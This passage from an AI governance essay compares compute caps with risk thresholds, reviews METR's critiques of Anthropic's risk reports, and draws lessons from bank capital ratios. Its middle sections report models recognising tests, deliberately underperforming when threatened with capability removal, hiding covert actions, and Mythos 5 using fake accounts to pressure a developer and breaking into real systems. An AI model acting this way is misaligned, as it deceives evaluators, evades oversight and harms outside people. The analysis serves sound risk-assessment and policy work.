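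A lasting compute limit might also lead developers to look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent methods favour large runs because companies expected to have more compute every year. A regulator who relied on slower progress would have to watch for a shift to small-run methods, because it could use up the cap's safety margin within a few years.

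### Warning signs and repairs

For each failure, the table lists a sign that it is happening and what a regulator could do about it. Counting the compute used in every stage of a model's training would keep the rule a simple compute count. Most of the other fixes require testing what models can do, or inspecting more closely who is using them and how.

| Failure | Caps it breaks | Warning sign | Available repair |
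|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | One run and total | New models match older ones with less compute | Lower the cap at the measured rate; restrict research |
| Added reinforcement learning | Mainly one run | Ability rises while pretraining compute stays level | Count every training stage; also cap total compute |
| More compute at inference | One run and total | Results keep improving with longer or repeated attempts | Test models with generous inference budgets; monitor large-scale use |
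| Distillation | One run; total if the teacher is another developer's | Small models quickly approach larger ones; automated accounts send huge numbers of queries | Restrict access to the strongest models; count the teacher's compute |
| Reuse and fine-tuning | One run and total, if several developers contribute | Modified versions clearly outperform the published original | Add up all training a model has received; limit the release of parameters |
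| Training over small clusters | One run and total, by hiding the work | Developers train large models over slow connections | Register smaller clusters; limit their memory; check internet traffic |
| Specialised models | One run and total | A small model matches large ones at a dangerous task | Set lower limits for sensitive data; test for the specific ability |

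## How far present risk estimates can be trusted

A compute cap fails if training methods improve faster than regulators lower it, while a risk threshold fails if risk estimates are too low, which assessors may not notice. An estimate can be too low because analysts left out a scenario, tests missed what a model can or would do, experts misjudged probabilities, or whoever made the estimate wanted a low figure. Nobody has measured how much error these problems together cause in estimates of catastrophic AI risk. But Anthropic publishes risk estimates for its own models, and METR's reviews of those estimates show how the problems arise.

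### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment estimate

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on July 15. The strongest were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model slightly more capable overall. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It was considering the danger that a model would, on its own initiative, use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

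Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause harm, from quietly making little effort on safety research to copying itself to outside computers. For each kind of misalignment, it considers how likely the problem is to exist, how much harm it would do and how likely the company is to prevent that harm. Much of the argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving signs. If that claim is wrong, the absence of observed sabotage loses most of its value as evidence that there is none, and several other parts of the argument also weaken.

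Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

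Limited ability is easier to observe than good intentions. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and made poor choices in open-ended research. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A model with those weaknesses would struggle to carry out a long sabotage campaign, whatever its intentions. Evidence of good intentions is useful only if the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is watching.

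However, a risk estimate that relies on a model's limited ability soon goes out of date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted an earlier estimate partly because the models' abilities were limited, and Anthropic's models have become much more capable since. A compute cap could keep such estimates reliable for longer by slowing the growth of ability.

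Anthropic had already conceded several of METR's points. Its report warns that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that they might recognise tests more often, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow. Anthropic had also largely agreed with the reviews of its 2025 report.

METR has been similarly critical of Anthropic's estimates of the risk from AI automating research and development. In February 2026, Anthropic rated this risk very low. Its models had reached the top of most relevant tests, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own later tests, and because nobody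 had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field.

METR had much more access for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while faulting the evidence for them. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of 2026, but less reassuring about the method, which regulators would have to rely on when the risk was higher.

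### Scenarios nobody listed

Leaving out a scenario can only lower an estimate. Suppose analysts list eight ways for a catastrophe to happen and give each a 0.01 percent chance a year. The total is about 0.08 percent, below a threshold of 0.1 percent. A ninth way that nobody thought of, with a chance of 0.05 percent, would bring the real risk to about 0.13 percent. Anthropic claims in its report that its list of scenarios is sufficient, but supports this essentially by saying that its staff searched carefully and found no others.

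In the summer of 2026, several AI models caused harm during tests that were supposed to be safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The harm wasn't catastrophic, but it came from the testing itself, which a risk analyst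 might easily treat only as a source of evidence.

Analysts can also wrongly assume that a safeguard is working. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers had had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. It then revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. Any estimate made in those months was too low if it relied on complete coverage.

### What tests miss

A model that fails a dangerous task in a test may still be able to do it with better instructions, more time or better tools, so a failure is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. It would have needed more hard tasks, which take time to build.

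Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for random guessing.

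A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as hiding information from users. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they report that the rate of such actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a varied set of tests. But they also found that the model misbehaved less when its reasoning mentioned being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

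Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the tasks it treats as real and 0.5 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 percent, less than a third of the true rate. If its successor recognises 99 percent of tests, they will measure about 0.55 percent. The successor would look safer even though its behaviour in real use hadn't changed.

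Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. METR raised the same concern in March 2026 as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, saying that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment.

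A model can also deliberately do badly on a test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and documents indicating that the developers would remove some of their abilities if they scored well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 percent of the questions correctly without this threat and 34 percent with it. The experiment shows that a model can underperform on purpose when it has an obvious reason to, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary tests.

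METR looked for such underperformance in OpenAI's GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also revealed many cases of cheating. The check works only if the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights Anthropic's disclosure that its training had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to write what the grader rewards.

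Risk estimates are usually too low when a model recognises a test or underperforms in it, but they can be too high when the model mistakes a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during exercises. The evaluators had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that attacks what it believes is a simulated target might behave better if it knew the target was real, so an analyst who treated these attacks as deliberate attacks on real systems could overestimate how often the model would knowingly carry one out.

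### Why experts stay far apart

Even experts who have seen the same evidence give very different probabilities. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters predicted disasters over the rest of the century. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments for months and could earn prizes for persuading others. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports these median estimates:

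| Outcome by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The discussions did little to bring the groups' views closer. The institute then recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for a longer exchange. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that the worried group lowered its median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics raised theirs from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The two medians still differed by a factor of more than 160.

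Both studies predate today's models, and some participants may have changed their minds. Neither group is clearly the better guide. Specialists know more about AI, but many chose the field because they were already worried about it. Superforecasters have good records, but those records cover questions that resolve within months or a few years.

When assessors disagree this much, the result depends more on who is chosen than on most of what they might discover. It also depends on how the regulator combines their estimates. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, which differs from each estimate by the same factor, is about 1.5 percent. If the limit were 5 percent, the developer would fail under the ordinary average but pass under the geometric mean.

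Experts may also appear to disagree because they are answering different questions. The "low" risk rating in Anthropic's report covers particular models as they stood in July 2026, whereas the researcher in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* was talking about AI in general. A regulator can't use a forecast for the century to decide whether to stop next month's release.

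### No record to check against

People trust weather forecasters because anyone can check their record. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. A forecaster whose probabilities match how often it rains is well calibrated.

Nobody can check estimates of a rare catastrophe by comparing them with outcomes. If the true risk is 0.1 percent a year, there is a 99 percent chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. If it's 1 percent a year, the chance is still 90 percent, so ten years without a catastrophe barely help to tell the two apart. Without other evidence, it would take about 3,000 years without one to be 95 percent confident that the risk was no higher than 0.1 percent. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to check the estimate. AI models also change every few months, so the absence of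 a catastrophe with one model is limited evidence about the next.

When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it relied partly on the fact that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such a record can rule out frequent serious harm, but it is much weaker evidence against rare failures or against the possibility that the model is waiting for a better opportunity.

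Estimates of common behaviour are easier to check. In June 2026 OpenAI tested a method of predicting a model's behaviour before release by simulating how people would use it. Its predictions of how often particular behaviours would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. However, the method couldn't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million messages is fifty times too rare for it to measure, but would happen 100 times a day if users sent a billion messages a day.

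Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra considers it hard to say confidently how high the risk could be, even over the next few months, because AI that improves itself could suddenly become far more capable. Collecting more results on today's models doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

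### Who makes the estimate

Anthropic wrote the August report about its own products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's list of commercial pressures and retreats, including deals for $500 billion of compute and a new safety policy that drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risk is low enough. Anthropic has also filed for a stock market listing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies by citing decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and strictly filtering biological requests. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic doesn't always put commercial interests first, but they don't show that its risk estimates are unbiased.

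Risk estimates can be biased without anyone being dishonest. In the survey of 16 employees, Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the result look slightly more reassuring. The company also chooses the thresholds for judging its models, and it changed the one for automated AI research after its previous report. Like banks that calculate their own risk, it has an incentive to arrive at low figures.

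An outside reviewer reduces this problem, but Anthropic has controlled much of what METR could see and publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but didn't use it, and METR kept all its conclusions. For METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic supplied most of the main evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and could edit METR's summary. Anthropic also gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders therefore couldn't fully check METR's conclusions.

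Anthropic had already loosened some of its terms by then. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September, after Anthropic promised such access, that the access would fall far short. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its cooperation at any time. Gyges adds that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of METR's people. METR discloses these ties, and its willingness to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. But all the reviews described here agreed that the risk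 was low, so nobody knows what would happen if METR told Anthropic to stop.

### When a poor estimate is still useful

A risk estimate can be useful even if its absolute value is badly wrong. If analysts underestimate every scenario by about the same factor, their ranking of the scenarios is still right, and a company can work on the worst one first. A range can also be more informative than a single number. If a regulator's limit falls below the whole range, the developer clearly has to reduce the risk. If the limit falls inside the range, the regulator at least knows that the evidence doesn't settle whether the risk exceeds the limit.

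Risk estimates are most dependable when they are used as reasons to stop. Missing scenarios, easy tests, models that underperform in testing and commercial interests mostly push a developer's estimate down, so an estimate too high for the developer to proceed deserves more trust than one just below the limit. The exception is an estimate from an assessor who wants AI development to stop for other reasons. This difference in trust supports the earlier suggestion that assessors should be able to stop a training run below a compute cap but not exempt a developer from the cap.

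AI companies have changed their plans because of judgments about risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed its development of new models and delayed a release, citing a safety review. The slowdown came after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Neither company said it acted because a numerical probability had crossed a limit.

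### How to make estimates better

Incident data would help most with identifying scenarios that risk estimates miss and measuring how often common failures happen, but only if people search the right records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. It found a fourth only while collecting more transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. It found no other cases as serious. The example also supports outside review, since preparing for it exposed a gap in the company's own search.

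Independent assessors mainly address conflicts of interest, and would do so better if the company couldn't choose, pay or dismiss them. They can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began to do this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But assessors also need more realistic tests and tools for reading a model's internal workings, because independence alone doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. This is hard when the best evidence is also commercially valuable, as Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment show.

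Regulators could reduce the effect of expert disagreement by scoring assessors on questions that resolve quickly, such as how many incidents of a given kind a company will report next quarter, and giving more weight to those who score best. Repeated failure would be a good reason to give an assessor's estimates less weight, though success with common incidents wouldn't prove that the assessor was right about a rare catastrophe.

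Regulators could also test whether assessors notice a planted danger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only send the model questions, without access to its parameters or training data. The result supports giving assessors such access. However, the researchers planted a goal they knew how to describe, and a more capable model might develop one that nobody expected and might work harder to hide it.

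## What bank regulation shows about simple ratios

Bank regulators face a choice much like the one between a compute cap and a risk threshold. They can judge a bank by the ratio of its capital to its total assets, or by a ratio that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Nobody can check estimates of catastrophic AI risk against a record of catastrophes, but there is a long record of bank failures. Hundreds of banks failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis that began in 2007, so researchers could check which ratio had been the better predictor.

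### Two ways to measure the same bank

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that comes from its owners, not from depositors or lenders. A bank with $8 billion of capital can lose up to $8 billion before it owes more than it owns. The two ratios are:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

In both cases, a higher figure means a safer bank. To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight and adds up the results. The first Basel Accord of 1988, an international agreement known as Basel I, set weights from 0 to 100 percent and required capital of at least 8 percent of risk-weighted assets. Two imaginary banks can meet this minimum exactly and still differ greatly:

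| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans (weight 100%) | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Mortgages (weight 50%) | None | $160 billion |
| Government bonds (weight 0%) | None | $220 billion |
| Total assets | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Capital | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 8% | 8% |
| Leverage ratio | 8% | 2% |

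If the weights are right, the banks are equally safe. In a crisis where corporate loans lose 8 percent of their value and mortgages lose 4 percent, each bank loses $8 billion. But if mortgages turn out to be as risky as corporate loans and also lose 8 percent, Bank B loses $14.4 billion, nearly twice its capital, while Bank A still loses $8 billion. The leverage ratio would have shown how much Bank B depended on the weights.

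Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks use their own models to estimate many of their risks. *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech by Haldane and Madouros (2012), reports that the number of calculations a large bank needed rose from single figures to several million within a generation.

### The largest banks in the crisis

Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Thirty-seven of them later failed, counting those that needed government intervention. On average, the failed banks had entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points below those of the survivors, a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios weren't significantly different.

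Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, extended this work to 116 banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed. Because the speech drew on early results from the same project, the two studies don't count as independent evidence. The median ratios at the end of 2006 were:

| | Failed banks | Surviving banks |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% |

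The researchers then looked for the threshold on each ratio that best separated the two groups. For the leverage ratio it was 4.15 percent. Of the banks that failed, 74 percent were below that level, compared with 35 percent of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best threshold for the risk-weighted ratio gave a gap of only about 22 points.

The Swiss bank UBS needed substantial government support. Its leverage ratio was just 1.7 percent, but it looked strong when the researchers compared its stock market value with its risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio gave no warning about the American bank Wachovia, which had a comfortable 5.6 percent but had invested heavily in subprime mortgages.

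The risk-weighted ratios in this study used the few fixed categories of Basel I, so the leverage ratio beat a fairly crude form of risk weighting. The comparison can't show how well the elaborate models of Basel II would have done.

### Smaller banks and the opposite result

When Haldane and Madouros repeated their test on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small and regional, the ranking reversed. The risk-weighted ratio helped to predict which 442 banks would fail, while the leverage ratio was not a statistically significant predictor.

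*Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) examined 417 failures among 7,686 American banks between 2008 and 2012, taking account of differences such as bad loans, profits and local house prices. The leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio each helped to predict failure a year ahead when used alone. Adding the risk-weighted ratio to the leverage ratio did not improve predictions for the largest tenth of banks, while the reverse was true for the smaller banks.

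Among Yang's large banks, the leverage ratio had only a slight advantage in the number of failures it predicted correctly. The sample also contains hardly any failures among the 100 largest American banks, because Yang didn't count government rescues as failures. So Yang's results for "large" banks mostly describe institutions much smaller than UBS.

Other evidence favours risk weighting more clearly. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, by Estrella, Park and Peristiani, used American data from 1988 to 1993. The two ratios predicted failure about equally well one or two years ahead, but risk-weighted ratios tended to do better over longer periods. Similarly, in Yang's data, banks that eventually failed had low risk-weighted ratios years in advance, while their leverage ratios fell below those of other banks only in the last two and a half to three years before failure.

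The Clearing House, a banking trade group that opposed strict leverage limits, compared the ratios of 8,000 American banks in an article for American Banker. Banks with higher risk-weighted ratios were less likely to fail, but banks with higher leverage ratios were more likely to fail. If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must own riskier assets, as Bank A does in the example. About 125 of the 400 banks that failed entered the crisis with leverage ratios above 10 percent. This result served the group's interests, but it agrees with what Haldane and Madouros found for small banks.

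One explanation for the split is that small banks mostly take local deposits and make ordinary loans, whose risks are easier to measure than those of a global bank's trading. Another is that the United States had regulated the leverage ratio since 1981, when few other countries did. American banks could respond to the limit by buying riskier assets, which made the ratio a worse guide to their safety.

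In a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues tested the second explanation on 76 of the world's largest banks. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, where regulators enforced the leverage ratio, while the leverage ratio was better elsewhere. This fits Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people have to meet a target for it. Buckmann and colleagues note that the regions may also have faced different risks.

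### Why a crude rule can predict better

A model with more information should predict better if it uses that information correctly, but first somebody has to estimate how much weight each piece deserves. Aikman and colleagues explain the difficulty with a standard formula:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that comes from a rule being too simple. Variance is the error that comes from fitting a rule to one limited set of data, when another set would have given a different answer. Noise is the part of the error that nobody can predict. A complex rule usually has less bias but more variance, and with little data the extra variance can outweigh the reduction in bias.

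Aikman and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers tried to predict London's temperature throughout the year from 30 noisy observations. A curve with ten adjustable terms besides its constant could fit those observations closely, but it predicted the rest of the year worse than a curve with two. A curve with three terms predicted best, ahead of both simpler and more complex curves.

Haldane and Madouros found the same effect in data on American banks. With only 100 banks to learn from, a model that combined five indicators of a bank's health predicted failures worse than any one of the indicators alone. It also did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, its predictions were better than that assumption but still worse than those from a single measure of a bank's cash and easily sold assets.

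Extreme losses make the problem worse, because a short record may not contain any. Aikman and colleagues used corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011 to simulate thousands of years of bank lending. Each simulated bank set its capital with a simplified Basel II model, based on the previous five years of defaults. Losses were supposed to exceed capital once in a thousand years, but they did so about ten times as often. After several calm years, the model estimated a low probability of default and the bank needed less capital, just before the next wave of defaults. In the simulations, capital set by the fixed weights of Basel I always covered losses on the loan portfolio as a whole.

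Part of the reason is that the model required only about two-thirds as much capital on average as the fixed weights. But when the researchers adjusted another set of fixed weights to require the same average capital as the model, the fixed weights still did better. The model did better only for the riskiest loans, where defaults were common enough to learn from, and there it required two to three times as much capital. The model needed about 20 years of data to reach its intended failure rate. Adding a simple floor under the estimated default rates greatly improved its results. It then had no shortfalls except in the riskiest class of loans, and generally needed less capital than the fixed weights.

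AI risk models have even less data, so experts must guess many of the inputs. A regulator who accepted a lower risk estimate after each quiet year would repeat the mistake of the simulated banks. These are good reasons not to rely on a risk threshold alone. But they support a compute cap only if compute tracks danger closely enough, because a simple rule with a large bias also predicts badly.

### How banks worked around each ratio

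A bank that uses its own model to measure risk can reduce its required capital by reporting lower risk. Under Basel I, a $100 mortgage had a risk weight of 50 percent, so the bank needed $4 of capital for it. Under later rules, some European banks' models produced average mortgage weights as low as 5 percent, which would cut the requirement to 40 cents. Sweden and Norway responded with minimum weights of 25 and 35 percent.

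Some mortgages are very safe, so lower weights don't prove manipulation. However, Yang cites Mariathasan and Merrouche, who found that banks reported less risk after adopting internal models, and that the drop was larger at banks short of capital. Yang also found that the largest American banks' risk-weighted ratios rose after the subprime crisis began in 2007, while their leverage ratios kept falling.

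The leverage ratio has the opposite weakness. A bank that must hold $4 of capital against every $100 of assets needs the same amount for government bonds as for credit card debt, so it has a reason to replace the bonds with something riskier and more profitable. In the earlier example, Bank A could exchange all its corporate loans for much riskier ones without changing its leverage ratio.

A bank can also take on obligations that don't appear among its assets, such as promises to lend money that customers haven't yet borrowed. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital, $100 billion of assets and $33 billion of such promises. Its leverage ratio is 4 percent under the old American definition, which left the promises out, but 3 percent if they count in full. Yang reports that large American banks had nearly $3 trillion of these off-balance-sheet exposures, compared with $12 trillion of ordinary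 assets.

Counting these promises closes the gap but complicates the ratio, because officials must decide how much of each promise to include. Banks have also lobbied for exemptions. GlobalCapital's *Leverage is in the eye of the beholder* describes exemptions for some derivatives and a US Treasury proposal to exempt cash and government bonds too. A compute cap with exceptions for medical models or safety research could become complicated in the same way.

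### Why Basel III kept both

Basel III, agreed in 2010 after the crisis, tightened the risk-weighted requirements and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent, which counts off-balance-sheet exposures. Regulators meant the leverage ratio as a backstop in case the risk weights were wrong. Under it, Bank B would need $12 billion of capital instead of $8 billion, however safe its models made its mortgages appear. The risk-weighted ratio would still require Bank A to hold more capital against corporate loans than against the same amount of mortgages.

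Buckmann and colleagues tested this combination together with a third ratio from Basel III, which measures how much of a bank's funding is stable. They marked a bank as likely to fail if it fell below the threshold on any of the three. The leverage ratio alone did as well as the combination for catching up to about 80 percent of failures. Beyond that point, the combination gave fewer false alarms. It also allowed a less demanding leverage threshold, catching 85 percent of failures with a threshold of 4.15 percent, compared with 5 percent when the leverage ratio was used alone.

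Basel III later added the output floor, a more direct check on banks' models. A bank that uses its own model must count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must count $72.5 billion.

Even opponents of a strict leverage limit accept a mild one. The Clearing House called a leverage ratio a sound precaution as a backstop, and objected mainly because American regulators had set theirs at twice the international level. By contrast, *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?* (Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont, 2023) used American data from 2000 to 2018 to predict bank failures and found that Basel III's capital requirements were too low. Even the right ratio gives little protection if regulators set it too low.

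### Basel III applied to frontier AI

In July 2026, Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapted six parts of Basel III to the models that AI companies use internally. They include stricter rules for the most important companies, plans for shutting a dangerous model down, and requirements that tighten when capabilities advance quickly. The central measure multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1:

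compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy describes how freely the model can act, and reach describes how many systems and people it could affect. In Mehta's example, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, and multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25. Because the company has disclosed too little to settle either factor, the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25, which raises the result to 6.4 × 10^25. That is above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. The model has also had too little independent testing and behaves unreliably in long tasks, so the company must restrict its access to other systems and submit to an outside evaluation. Using the top of each range gives companies a reason to disclose more, which a plain compute cap doesn't.

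A company could lower this measure, like risk-weighted assets, by arguing for more favourable inputs. If the company persuaded the regulator that the model's reach was 0.05 instead of 0.15, the central estimate would fall by two-thirds without any change to the model. Mehta expects companies to try this and suggests outside audits and standard tables for assigning the factors, with the tables modelled on the output floor.

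The leverage ratio isn't among the six parts that Mehta adapts. Its nearest equivalent would be a limit on training compute alone. Mehta's formula gives two models the same score if one has ten times the compute and a tenth of the reach of the other. If the larger model used 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would forbid it, whatever its developer claimed about reach.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes compute permits weighted by risk, so that developers save money by making their models safer and having them independently evaluated. Christoph prefers measuring physical compute to judging capability subjectively, but somebody would still have to judge the risk weights. If a model with half the weight needed half as many permits, lower weights would let developers use more compute in total. The government would need a second, unweighted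 limit to prevent this.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with a leverage ratio of 5 percent can lose up to 5 percent of its assets and stay solvent, even if the loss has a cause nobody foresaw. A compute cap may make a catastrophe less likely or less severe, but it doesn't set anything aside to cover the damage. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to the whole banking system if capital runs out, while no institution could do anything similar once a misaligned AI had spread.

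For the same reason, a cap on research's share of computing only partly resembles the leverage ratio. Both limit a proportion, so both let a company grow. But a bank at the limit must double its capital to double its assets, so its protection against losses grows too. An AI company at its cap must double its other computing to double its research, and most of that computing may serve more customers rather than add protection.

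An auditor can check a bank's assets against its debts and capital because the accounts have to balance. Mehta points out that AI capability has no equivalent accounts to check. Training compute is easier to measure, but a given amount produces more capable models each year.

The main difference between bank leverage limits and AI compute caps is the evidence available for setting them. Aikman and colleagues could choose a leverage threshold of 4.15 percent because they knew which 42 banks had failed, and could report how many failures the threshold correctly identified and how many false alarms it produced. Nobody can calculate either figure for a compute cap of 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, because no AI catastrophe has yet occurred.

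The evidence linking compute to capability comes from a period when no law capped compute. Similarly, most of the banks whose leverage ratios were such good warning signs in 2006 didn't have to meet a leverage limit. If Goodhart's law explains why the ratio was a less reliable warning sign in North America, a compute cap would also make compute a worse guide to capability, because developers would put more effort into everything the cap didn't count.

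## What each rule leaves uncertain

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways for a government to control something harmful, such as pollution, by taxing each tonne or limiting the number of tonnes. If the government knows what cleaning up will cost, both can give the same result. If it doesn't, a tax leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, and a limit leaves the cost uncertain. To use invented numbers, a tax of $40 a tonne might lead factories to remove 80 tonnes if cleaning up is cheap, but only 25 if it's expensive. If they must remove 50 tonnes instead, the last tonne may cost $25 or $80. Weitzman showed that a limit is better if the harm from an extra tonne rises faster than the cost of removing one, and a tax is better if the cost rises faster.

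The main rules proposed for frontier AI are limits, but choosing between them is like choosing between a limit and a tax, because each fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A rule that fixes how a company divides its compute, such as a cap on the share used for research, fixes the timing of progress and lets the risk vary with how well safety research goes. A risk ceiling fixes the monthly risk and lets the delay vary. By Weitzman's reasoning, a ceiling is attractive if a little more risk is much worse than a little more delay, while an allocation rule is attractive if a rival is so close that each month of delay does more harm than the last.

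### Three uses of compute and two sources of danger

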